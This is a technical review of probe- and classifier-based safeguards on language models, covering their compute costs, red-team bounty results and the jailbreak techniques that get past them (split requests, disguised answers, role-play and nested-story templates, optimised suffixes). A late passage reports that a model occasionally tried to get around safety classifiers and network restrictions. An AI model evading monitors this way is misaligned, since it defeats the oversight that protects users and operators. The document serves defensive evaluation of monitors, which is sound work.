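Reading every layer still takes little compute. A model with L layers and activations of length d gives the probe L × d numbers per token. Each needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 2Ld operations per token. The figure of 377,000 quoted earlier for Gemma 3 27B is too low because the paper assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096, while Google's released configuration has 62 layers of width 5,376. The correct figure is about 667,000. A separate model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 8 billion, still some 12,000 times as many as the probe.

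### The limits of the 1.4% figure

The test behind that figure used about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack Anthropic's safeguards tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their exchanges were used in training. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two separate exchange classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

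The exchanges were recordings, so nobody was adapting to the probe. An attacker who got an error message whenever the score crossed the threshold could reword the request and try again, and a fixed set of transcripts can't reproduce that. Anthropic later had people attack a live system that included such a probe, but that system also had a separate classifier behind the probe.

A language model graded the harmfulness of the whole answer. The scoring was lenient because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged the answer at any point while the model was writing. A flag on the last line of a thousand-token synthesis route would count as a success, although the user would already have read the route. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the method may underestimate the attack success rate.

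They also compared window sizes, losses and layers on the same kind of recorded data. If they chose the final settings from those comparisons, the 1.4% probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

The probe is also trained on the whole exchange, including the request, and the loss can put weight on tokens in the request if those have the highest scores. The result is therefore evidence that a probe using little compute can monitor an exchange well, but it doesn't show how much the probe gained from reading the answer.

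### A probe with no second model behind it

Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, tested a generation probe alone, with no separate classifier for doubtful cases. They guarded one open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with reasoning distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The probe reads a single layer and was trained on an in-house Chinese collection of prompts and answers in 49 categories, from state security to jailbreaks, labeled by Qwen3Guard. The probe therefore learns to imitate Qwen3Guard, and a high score on this data measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

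On 2,444 held-out examples, a linear probe reached an F1 of 0.892 and a small neural network with one hidden layer reached 0.941. The gap was widest for text that disguises words with homophones or look-alike characters. Detection improved sharply between layers 18 and 21 and then levelled off, so the researchers chose layer 21. They didn't test a probe that reads all layers together, the design that did best at Anthropic.

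An AI agent then ran 177 training experiments overnight to improve the design. Its best version, retrained on about 600,000 examples, reached 0.975 on validation data that the researchers also used to select models, so the figure isn't comparable with 0.941. One of the agent's changes departed from Anthropic's recipe by replacing the sliding average in the loss with the 16 highest-scoring tokens of each example, wherever they appeared. This raised the score by 0.008, a small gain on 2,000 validation examples, but it suggests that the best way of pooling scores depends on the data.

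The more informative test used human labels. Shu and colleagues took 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public English dataset, half of them unsafe. Two versions of Qwen3Guard, one that reads the finished answer and one that follows it token by token, each reached an F1 of about 0.85. The probe at its default threshold reached 0.50, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.35, so it caught about 175 of the 500 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 500 safe ones. Tuning the threshold to this task raised recall to 0.79 and F1 to 0.795, but precision fell to 0.80. The probe then wrongly flagged about 99 of the safe answers, a false-positive rate near 20%. That rate is too high for automatic blocking, and even the default threshold's 2.6% is far above the 0.1% that Anthropic uses.

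This is a harsh test in one way, because the probe was trained on Chinese text and the researchers describe English coverage as future work. It still shows how much a good score against a guard model's labels can conceal. The researchers describe the probe as the weaker classifier but argue for it because it needs far less memory and computation. It adds 8 megabytes of weights and about 0.6 billion operations per request, while a guard model adds 14 to 16 gigabytes and between 1.3 and 8 trillion operations. They suggest that operators use the probe as a first screen and run a full guard model only on the small share of answers it flags.

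The researchers also ran the probe inside the serving software while the model was generating, with trigger settings tuned separately for each benchmark. Measured against Qwen3Guard's labels, F1 was 0.90 on the Chinese data, 0.75 on BeaverTails prompts and 0.79 on a set of adversarial Chinese prompts. Scoring only every second token changed F1 by at most 0.01. Scoring every hundredth token reduced recall to between 0.19 and 0.27, because many unsafe passages were shorter than the gap between scored tokens.

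### Answers that the protected model never wrote

Another weakness of the human-labelled comparison is that the guarded model wrote none of the answers. The BeaverTails answers came from older models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The researchers ran them through the guarded model, saved the activations and scored them. Li and colleagues had already criticised this approach in earlier work on generation probes, objecting that an operator can't learn from such a test how much harmful content the probe would prevent once it is running.

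Activations depend on the tokens and not on how they were chosen, so a model that rereads its own answer computes the same activations, up to rounding, as when it wrote it. But another model's answers are different text. An older model may begin a harmful answer abruptly where a newer one opens with a disclaimer, and the newer model might have refused the request. A probe can therefore do well on stored answers, while the answers it is used on may have openings that were absent from its training data.

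To fix this, Li and colleagues built a benchmark from the guarded models' answers. Five text models and five models that also accept images answered prompts from four safety datasets, giving 268,000 prompt-answer pairs. Another language model, Kimi-K2, labelled the answers for three of the datasets, and the creators of the fourth, S-Eval, supplied its labels. Kimi-K2 agreed with human judgement 97% of the time in a check on one dataset. It was instructed to count a refusal as harmless, even if it comes with safety advice. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B, with an answer flagged as soon as any token triggers the detector. ShieldHead and DSA are two earlier detectors that read activations.

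| Detector | F1, WildGuard prompts | F1, S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| DSA, simplest version | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| ShieldHead | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on the benchmark | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma 2, retrained on the benchmark | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Kelp's large lead over Llama Guard 3 as released comes partly from its training data. After the researchers retrained Llama Guard 3 on the same benchmark, it did better than Kelp on one set of prompts and worse on the other. This suggests that a small detector on activations can compete with a text model of 8 or 9 billion parameters when both are trained on the guarded model's own answers.

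The researchers also replaced every flagged answer with a standard refusal, which reduced the share of harmful answers on the WildGuard prompts from 16.5% to 2.0%. This comes close to measuring how much harm a detector prevents, but it again counts an answer flagged at any point as if none of it had reached the user.

A further experiment weakens the original criticism. Li and colleagues trained Kelp on one model's activations as it read answers written by other models. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as its own. Answers from Llama 3.1 worked notably worse, especially when any token could trigger a flag, but mixing answers from several models closed much of the gap. Stored answers are therefore usable for training if they resemble what the guarded model writes, although testing on them is still weak evidence about performance in deployment.

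Later studies meet the objection to different degrees.

| Study | Answers used in training | Answers used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Synthetic exchanges | Recorded attacks on Anthropic's models |
| Shu and colleagues | Answers from a language model the paper doesn't name | The guarded model's own in the live test, BeaverTails in the test on human labels |
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Public datasets and synthetic answers | Public benchmarks, and the guarded model's own answers during generation |

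On some of its benchmarks, *AERIC* (2026), a study of monitors for harmful dialogue, lets the guarded model finish each answer, then replays the same answer through every monitor and records when each would first have fired. Differences in the results therefore can't come from one monitor having been given an easier answer.

Other work does not answer the objection. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, list early termination among the advantages of their probes on Llama 3.1, but they trained the probes on public datasets, mainly to classify prompts, and did not test stopping an answer partway. Mitra tested a probe on the first tokens that the guarded model generated, but called those results unsupported in a later note.

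Even a test on the guarded model's own answers can fail to show that a detector uses the answer. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, harmful answers in the usual datasets almost always start out harmful, so a guard can score well from the prompt alone. This seems to conflict with the 1.25% that Li and colleagues measured, but the datasets differ, and the two studies may also define harmful differently, since an answer can be clearly heading towards a bomb recipe well before its first dangerous word. Either way, if most harmful requests in a dataset come with harmful answers, and most harmless requests with harmless ones, a generation probe can learn to recognise the request from the information that attention carries forward and ignore the answer.

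The data for SingProbe includes generated harmful answers to each unsafe prompt as well as refusals or safe alternatives, so a probe cannot tell from the prompt alone whether the answer is harmful. To score well on these pairs, it must use the answer.

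## The case for judging request and answer together

A detector that runs while the model writes can use both the request and the answer. A generation probe already does this to some extent, because attention carries information from the request into every later activation. A text classifier can do it too if it receives the whole conversation. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from Anthropic, which first guarded its models with two text classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer, and later replaced them with a single classifier for both.

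### Where two separate classifiers fail

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that attackers exploited two weaknesses in the pair. An attacker could split a harmful request across harmless text, so that it looked innocent until the model put it together. An attacker could also have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless without the request.

The request classifier had to decide before the model had reassembled the pieces of a split-up request. The output-only classifier ran later, but without the request it couldn't tell what an innocent word in the answer stood for. An attacker who both split up the request and disguised the answer could get past each classifier, even if someone reading the whole conversation would have understood it. The missing request doesn't explain every successful attack, though, because a classifier can recognise many disguised answers without seeing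 the request.

These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4, allowed to reason before choosing, correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond with no attack, 32.3% under one attack that split the request and disguised the answer, and 49% under another. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the first attack left the model only about 7 points above that.

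A jailbreak that produces wrong answers gives an attacker little help, so this loss of accuracy helps the defender. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts that the researchers expect attackers to find new ones that reduce it less. Neither attack used wording that only the request could explain, so the figures don't measure the loss of accuracy from the attacks to which an output-only classifier is most vulnerable. GPQA also tests reasoning on difficult problems, and somebody who only wants the model to write out a known procedure might lose less accuracy.

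### How an exchange classifier works

Like a request classifier, an exchange classifier scores the request before the model writes anything. As the model writes, the classifier receives each new batch of answer tokens and scores the conversation so far. Prompt caching stores the classifier's computations on earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to process a long request again for every batch.

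Anthropic's existing request classifier worked well on whole exchanges, so the researchers used it unchanged instead of training a new one. They expected it to catch requests split into fragments in particular, because a model that reassembles the fragments often produces text resembling the ciphers the classifier had already learned to block.

If the same classifier reads the answer as well as the request and its threshold stays the same, it still blocks every request it blocked before, and does so before the first answer token. But each extra batch it reads is another chance for a false alarm, so an operator may need a higher threshold to keep the total number of false alarms constant. The researchers set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

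### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic then paid people to attack both systems. Participants tried to find a single strategy that would make a guarded model give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The largest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model had supplied, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

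Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand queries. They found 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, or 0.0089 per thousand, which is less than half the pair's rate.

The counts are too small to establish that difference. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally hard to break, three or four of the 15 vulnerabilities should have been found in it. The chance of finding two or fewer is about 25% by a one-sided binomial test, which the paper does not report. Even this test overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats every query as independent, while one attacker may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

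The contrast is even weaker for the most serious attacks, those that got answers to all eight questions. Attackers found four against the pair and one against the exchange classifier, or 0.0058 and 0.0044 per thousand queries respectively. By the attackers' own estimates, the four took an average of 27 hours to find. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but that figure comes from a single case.

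The two systems also differed in the size of the model that read the answer. In the pair, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 read the request and a smaller model read the answer. In the new system, the Haiku-based classifier read both, which took about 50% more compute than the pair. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using a larger model to read the answer, rather than from reading it together with the request. An output-only classifier of the same size would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers didn't test one.

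The classifiers also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because Anthropic's earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on earlier models and attacks.

Both systems consisted of text classifiers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to probes. A generation probe already receives some information about the request through attention, so adding the request would help it less than it would help a text classifier that previously read only the answer.

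### Replacing the first classifier with a probe

Reading whole exchanges with a Haiku-sized model was expensive, so the researchers built a cascade. A small exchange classifier screened all the traffic and passed on about 10% of it to a second one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first classifier was about a third as expensive as the second. If running the second on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

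1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so making the second stage more selective would have saved little. The obvious way to save more was to find a first stage that needed less compute.

The production system uses a probe to monitor every exchange while the model generates its answer, and the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based exchange classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system needs only about 0.055 times the compute of running the classifier on all traffic. This is roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used, which matches the reported eightfold saving.

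If the probe doesn't escalate an exchange, its verdict stands and the answer continues. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, a probability of 0.44. If the classifier's score is 1 instead, the combined score is 1.55, a probability of 0.82. The classifier can thus overrule a high probe score, but only with a clearly negative score. It can't catch an attack that keeps the probe's score low, because such an attack never reaches it.

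The four systems compare as follows, with the cost of the original pair set to 100.

| System | Guarded model in the attacks | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier and output-only classifier | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
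| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a share of the pair's compute, not the guarded model's. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, while the first published version of its classifiers added 23.7%.

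Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. This is the lowest rate in the table, but an estimate based on a single event is imprecise. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.024 per thousand queries, which is higher than the rate measured for the original pair. Comparing the system with the earlier cascade, 1 in 198,000 against 5 in 569,000, gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the attacks provide no evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. They do show that Anthropic could remove most of the extra computation without any visible loss of protection.

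The comparison with the pair is stronger when all three systems that read whole exchanges are pooled. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, against 13 in 695,000 to the pair. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the exchange systems would occur about 4.5% of the time, which is modest support for reading request and answer together. The systems also differed in other ways, including newer classifiers and, in the two later campaigns, four new questions and a different reward structure. Some of those changes probably helped the attackers, since Anthropic gave them the old questions and grading rubrics to practise on.

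The bounty programme has limits as a test. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters had found none that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. For the production system, the paper reports only the bounty campaign, so we can't tell whether the same experts would have found universal jailbreaks for that system too.

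Anthropic's announcement compares the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its first published classifiers, an 87% drop. In the table, Anthropic's own later implementation of that first design refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third when both systems benefit from recent engineering. The production system also refused more traffic than either system in the middle two rows. The announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. The researchers measured it from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts.

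### Why a probe and a classifier beat two classifiers

The researchers tested pairs of detectors on the recorded attacks described in the previous section. For each pair, they took a weighted average of the two raw scores, choosing the weights that let the fewest attacks through. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together did best, substantially better than either alone. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the smaller text classifier helped only a little, even though that pair took more compute.

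Their explanation is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. They ranked all the attacks by each detector's score and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two detectors are equally good, and each one's score on an attack is the right value plus a random error of standard deviation σ. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average of the two scores has an error with variance

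σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If ρ = 1, the detectors always err together and averaging achieves nothing. If ρ = 0, averaging halves the variance. For attacks whose correct score is 2σ above the threshold, one detector with normally distributed errors misses 2.3%. Averaging two detectors reduces this to 2.0% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.7% if the correlation is 0.3. These correlations are invented for illustration, but they show that a second detector can be nearly worthless when its errors are similar to the first's.

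The difference has two likely sources. The text classifiers are separate models that Anthropic trained in the same way on the same kind of data, so they probably miss some of the same attacks. The probe reads the guarded model's own activations and is also a much simpler kind of detector. No experiment in the paper varies one of these without the other. The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates the results for all the combinations, although equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

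Both detectors in the best combination read the whole exchange, so the gain comes from combining a probe with a text model. It is not evidence for pairing a request detector with an answer detector. Anthropic's original system used that pairing and had the highest rate of vulnerabilities in the table.

On the recorded attacks, a cascade of probe and classifier outperformed the Haiku-based classifier with a hundredth of its compute. The production system sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so it reduces compute by a smaller factor, about 18.

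In its announcement, Anthropic gives another reason to include a probe, saying that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier warned of the opposite, that a direct attack might work better on a probe than on a separate classifier. The campaign against the production system can't show which view is right, because the attackers faced the probe and the classifier together.

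### What companies deployed in 2026

Several companies have since described safeguards of this general type in less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) describes what happens when that model's classifiers detect work on cyberattacks, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a filter on requests.

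| System | What the system monitors | Detector | What happens on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The whole exchange, during generation | Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | The system refuses |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, cyber safeguards | Use of the model for cyber tasks | Classifiers | An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, higher-risk uses | The model's activations as it runs | Activation classifiers, then a separate check | The answer pauses until the check blocks it or lets it resume |
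| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, all conversations | Messages in the conversation | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning model | The reasoning model blocks high-risk answers |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | The request | Input filter | The filter refuses |

OpenAI's activation classifiers read the model's activations, so they are probes in the sense used here, though OpenAI hasn't said whether they are linear. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system stops streaming text to the user and a separate check examines the content. OpenAI first used this system with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trains new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI's description doesn't specify which tokens the classifiers score, but stopping the stream only makes sense if they run while the answer is being sent.

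A second system, from OpenAI, covers all conversations. Its first tier decides only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, using some classifiers that read activations and some that don't. If any of them flags the conversation, a language model trained to reason about safety policy decides which category of threat the answer falls into, if any, and blocks answers in high-risk categories. A biology student's innocent question may therefore reach the second tier, whereas Anthropic's probe would try to keep it from getting that far. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's first tier as a test of topic and their own as a test for jailbreak attempts. A topic test doesn't need to judge intent, but the second tier, which uses more compute, has to process more harmless conversations.

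OpenAI evaluated its misuse monitors as a whole, so the results don't isolate the contribution of the activation classifiers. Outside tests don't isolate it either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count both the model's own refusals and blocks by the monitors. Four private firms tried to jailbreak the system, with feedback on which stage had blocked them, and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations.

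When Anthropic's classifiers detect cyber use, a weaker model answers in place of Fable 5, so a user flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. As a result, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations, while Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable cyber model at the time, scores far higher on tasks such as exploit development. The protection depends on correctly judging that the weaker model is safe to use for the task.

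Later Anthropic models keep most of this policy. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Claude Opus 5 has the same exception. According to NeuralTrust, a security company that sells similar products, the cyber safeguards on Opus 5 use a probe on all traffic that escalates to a trained language-model classifier, the same two stages as the production system for Sonnet 4.5. This vendor's summary is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own documents.

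xAI reports that its input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Direct requests are the easy case, though, and the attacks that defeated Anthropic's pair of classifiers avoided making one. xAI lists real-time safety monitoring among the additional mitigations it may explore.

Kramár and colleagues at Google studied request probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the newer Gemini 4 Argon in a separate entry dated 13 October 2026, and results from the older model can't establish how Google protects the newer one.

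A flag can also have consequences after the conversation ends. OpenAI may send accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors for automated or human review, apply a stricter refusal policy to them, or ban them. In a report on the risks of its models, Anthropic lists offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers. Such reviews can use lower thresholds than live blocking because a false alarm doesn't interrupt an answer. They can also combine evidence from several conversations that each look harmless.

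All of these safeguards treat the user as the likely source of harm, but an AI system acting on its own can cause harm that nobody requested. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for this on Astra, which reads the model's written reasoning and actions as well as the conversation. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but because it runs while the model works, OpenAI warns that a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions.

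## Harmful requests disguised in ordinary language

Suppose the kitchen chemist instead asks for a scene from a play in which a dying chemist dictates his method for making a nerve agent to his granddaughter, including every quantity. The model can follow this request at once because it is in plain English and, unlike a split request, needs no reassembly. A probe on the request may miss the harm because most of the text is about a deathbed, but a probe on the answer may still catch it once the character starts listing quantities.

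### The last token of a disguised request

Doda tested probes with the design of SafeSwitch, a published safety system. The SafeSwitch probe compresses the activation at the last token of the prompt to 64 numbers and uses them to classify the request. If the probe flags the request, a second component switches on and makes the model refuse. If the probe misses a harmful request, that component stays off and the request goes straight to the model. Doda used the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalents for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All three probes were trained on undisguised prompts.

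Doda made the disguised prompts by taking harmful requests that were not in the probes' training data and inserting them into jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play, adversarial framing or instructions to obey. This gave 900 prompts per model. The "whole prompt" columns show results for a remedy described below.

| Model | Plain requests flagged | Disguised requests flagged, last token | Disguised requests flagged, whole prompt | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged, last token | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged, whole prompt |
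|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed 250, 118 and 328 of the 900 disguised requests. The same probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the misses. A larger probe, which compresses to 1,024 numbers instead of 64, raised detection by six points on Llama and by less than one on Mistral, but lowered it by eight on OLMo3.

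Doda then ran the same probe on every token of the missed prompts. Token matching located the original request in 87 of Llama's misses, 65 of Mistral's and 127 of OLMo3's. In all 279 cases, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere inside the request but was below it at the last token of the prompt. The average peak inside the request was 0.998 on Llama and Mistral and 0.946 on OLMo3, while the average score at the last token was between 0.12 and 0.17. Harmful requests without a template scored 0.89 or more on average at the last token. Doda concludes that the probe misses these prompts because it reads the last token, where the template shifts the activation away from the pattern that the probe learned.

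The high peaks don't strongly support this explanation, because Doda trained the probe on last tokens only, and it scores almost anything high elsewhere in a prompt. Its highest score passed the threshold on every harmless XSTest prompt too, and on Llama the average peak for those prompts was also 0.998. A peak inside a harmful request therefore doesn't show that the probe detected the harm there. The right comparison would have been a harmless request in the same template. The matching also failed on 417 of the 696 misses, perhaps because some templates alter the request, so the explanation has direct support in only 40% of the misses.

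A geometric test supports the same conclusion less ambiguously. The probe's 64 weight vectors span a small part of activation space, and nothing outside that part affects the probe's output. Doda subtracted the average activation of the harmless training prompts from that of the missed jailbreaks, and measured how much of the difference's squared length lay in that part. The share was 3.5% on Llama, 2.4% on Mistral and 3.2% on OLMo3, compared with 9% to 13% for plain harmful prompts. A random direction would give about 1.6%, since the vectors span 64 of the 4,096 dimensions in these models' activations. The probes could therefore detect very little of what distinguishes a missed jailbreak from a harmless prompt.

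### Using the whole prompt

Flagging a prompt whenever any token scores high would catch every jailbreak and also every XSTest prompt. Doda instead modelled how activations change from token to token. The method compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers, keeping the directions in which activations vary most, and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which produces values around its own average. For the T tokens of a user's message, z, the score is

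s = [log p(z | harmful model) − log p(z | harmless model)] / T

If the harmful model assigns a 100-token message a log-probability of −5,000 and the harmless model assigns it −5,200, the score is 2, so the message looks more like the harmful prompts than the harmless ones. Doda set the threshold using only undisguised training prompts.

This method recovered 236 of the 250 misses on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. It also flagged fewer harmless XSTest prompts than the last-token probe, so the improvement doesn't come just from a lower threshold. This is the study's best evidence that the earlier tokens carry information missing from the last token's score. But because Doda never put harmless requests into the templates, the method may partly be detecting the templates. Doda offers it as a diagnostic tool, not a defence, and nobody has tried to attack it.

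Google's preferred request probe already pools scores over the whole prompt in both training and use, which avoids the problem of spurious peaks. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The positions a probe reads therefore explain some of the misses, but probably not all.

Doda didn't let the models answer. They might have refused some of the 696 missed requests, and the study can't show whether their answers to the others would have revealed that the requests were harmful.

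### Missing from the activations, or present and unused

A jailbreak might work because its disguise removes every sign of harm from the model's activations, or the model might answer even though signs of harm remain. Liu, He and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) and call it a "recognition–enforcement gap".

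They trained a small neural network at every layer of seven open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to classify the activation at the last prompt token. They then added short phrases to harmful prompts that a model had refused. Some phrases declared the content fictional or artistic, one asked the model to imagine being a detective, and others inserted an irrelevant sentence about flowers. They report that phrases that changed the apparent meaning cut refusals by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. The argument rests mainly on these two figures, but they appear only in the paper's discussion, without a supporting table, and it is unclear whether they are relative changes or percentage points.

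Every wrapper weakened detection in at least one layer. On Qwen3-4B, the phrase declaring the content fictional barely affected detection in the early layers but prevented most of it in the last layers. Phrases added after the request did the most damage in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are the layers the argument relies on. To address this, the researchers combined several layers into one detector, which flagged about 91% of a public set of jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B.

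The training data is a larger problem. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of pornographic images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 cheerful sentences about home life. A probe could separate these two groups without learning anything about dangerous requests. On a test set that mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, the combined detector for Qwen3-4B had a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.9996 and an accuracy of 0.844. These figures imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful and that the detector also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 96% for Llama-3.1-8B. A detector that flags nearly everything will score well on jailbreak prompts whatever it has learned, and adding a phrase about fiction will hardly change its score.

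The evidence on refusals also has a gap. The "generative judgment" baseline in the paper's tables asks the model to rate a prompt's safety from 0 to 100, but it doesn't test whether the model refuses the prompt.

The conclusion may still be right, because Zhao, Huang and colleagues found, with better-matched data, that harmful instructions which a model obeyed still grouped mostly with other harmful instructions. The USENIX results add little to that finding, but the paper's adaptive attacks are more informative. An attacker with access to the model's weights, who optimised a string of characters added to the end of the request, fooled a single-layer detector every time, in an average of 13 steps. Against the combined detector, the success rate reached 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of such attacks as "effectively infeasible".

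### What the answer reveals

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) more directly supports the claim that the answer exposes a disguise. The researchers applied the same activation score at the end of the prompt and at each token of the answer. They collected activations from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions and fitted a cluster to each group. A new activation's score is its distance from the harmless cluster minus its distance from the harmful one, with each distance scaled by how widely that cluster spreads. For example, scaled distances of 12 from the harmless cluster and 7 from the harmful one give a score of 5.

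At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the average score was often in the range of harmless prompts. As the model wrote its answer, the score rose into the harmful range on all three models plotted, almost immediately on Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B. This supports the idea that disguised harmful use is easier to detect from the answer than from the request, but it is not a fair test of detection from the prompt. The paper shows the prompt scores only in graphs, without detection rates, and a probe trained to find disguised requests might separate them from harmless ones much better than a distance to two clusters does.

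One of the paper's examples shows how easy it is to overrate the effect. A user asks for a survival guide set in a science-fiction world, full of euphemisms, and dictates an opening line that introduces a tutorial on manipulating people. The monitor's score crosses the threshold 16 tokens into the answer, while the model is copying that line. The request already contained the harmful phrase in plain words, so a request probe that scored every token would have had the same chance to catch it.

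The complete system flags an answer when its smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Generation then pauses while the guarded model, given a separate instruction, judges the request and the answer so far. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on 100 harmful tasks against four open models, and compared the system with text guards that screened only the request. The table gives the success rates of six attacks written mostly in ordinary language, averaged here over the four models.

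| Disguise (name of attack) | No detector | Llama Guard 3 on the request | Qwen3Guard on the request | Monitor and judge on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template (AIM) | 61% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzzer) | 82% | 67% | 0% | 1% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 64% | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| Rewritten and nested in another task (ReNeLLM) | 76% | 29% | 11% | 6% |
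| Built up over several turns (ActorAttack) | 79% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| Stories within stories (DeepInception) | 78% | 60% | 34% | 14% |

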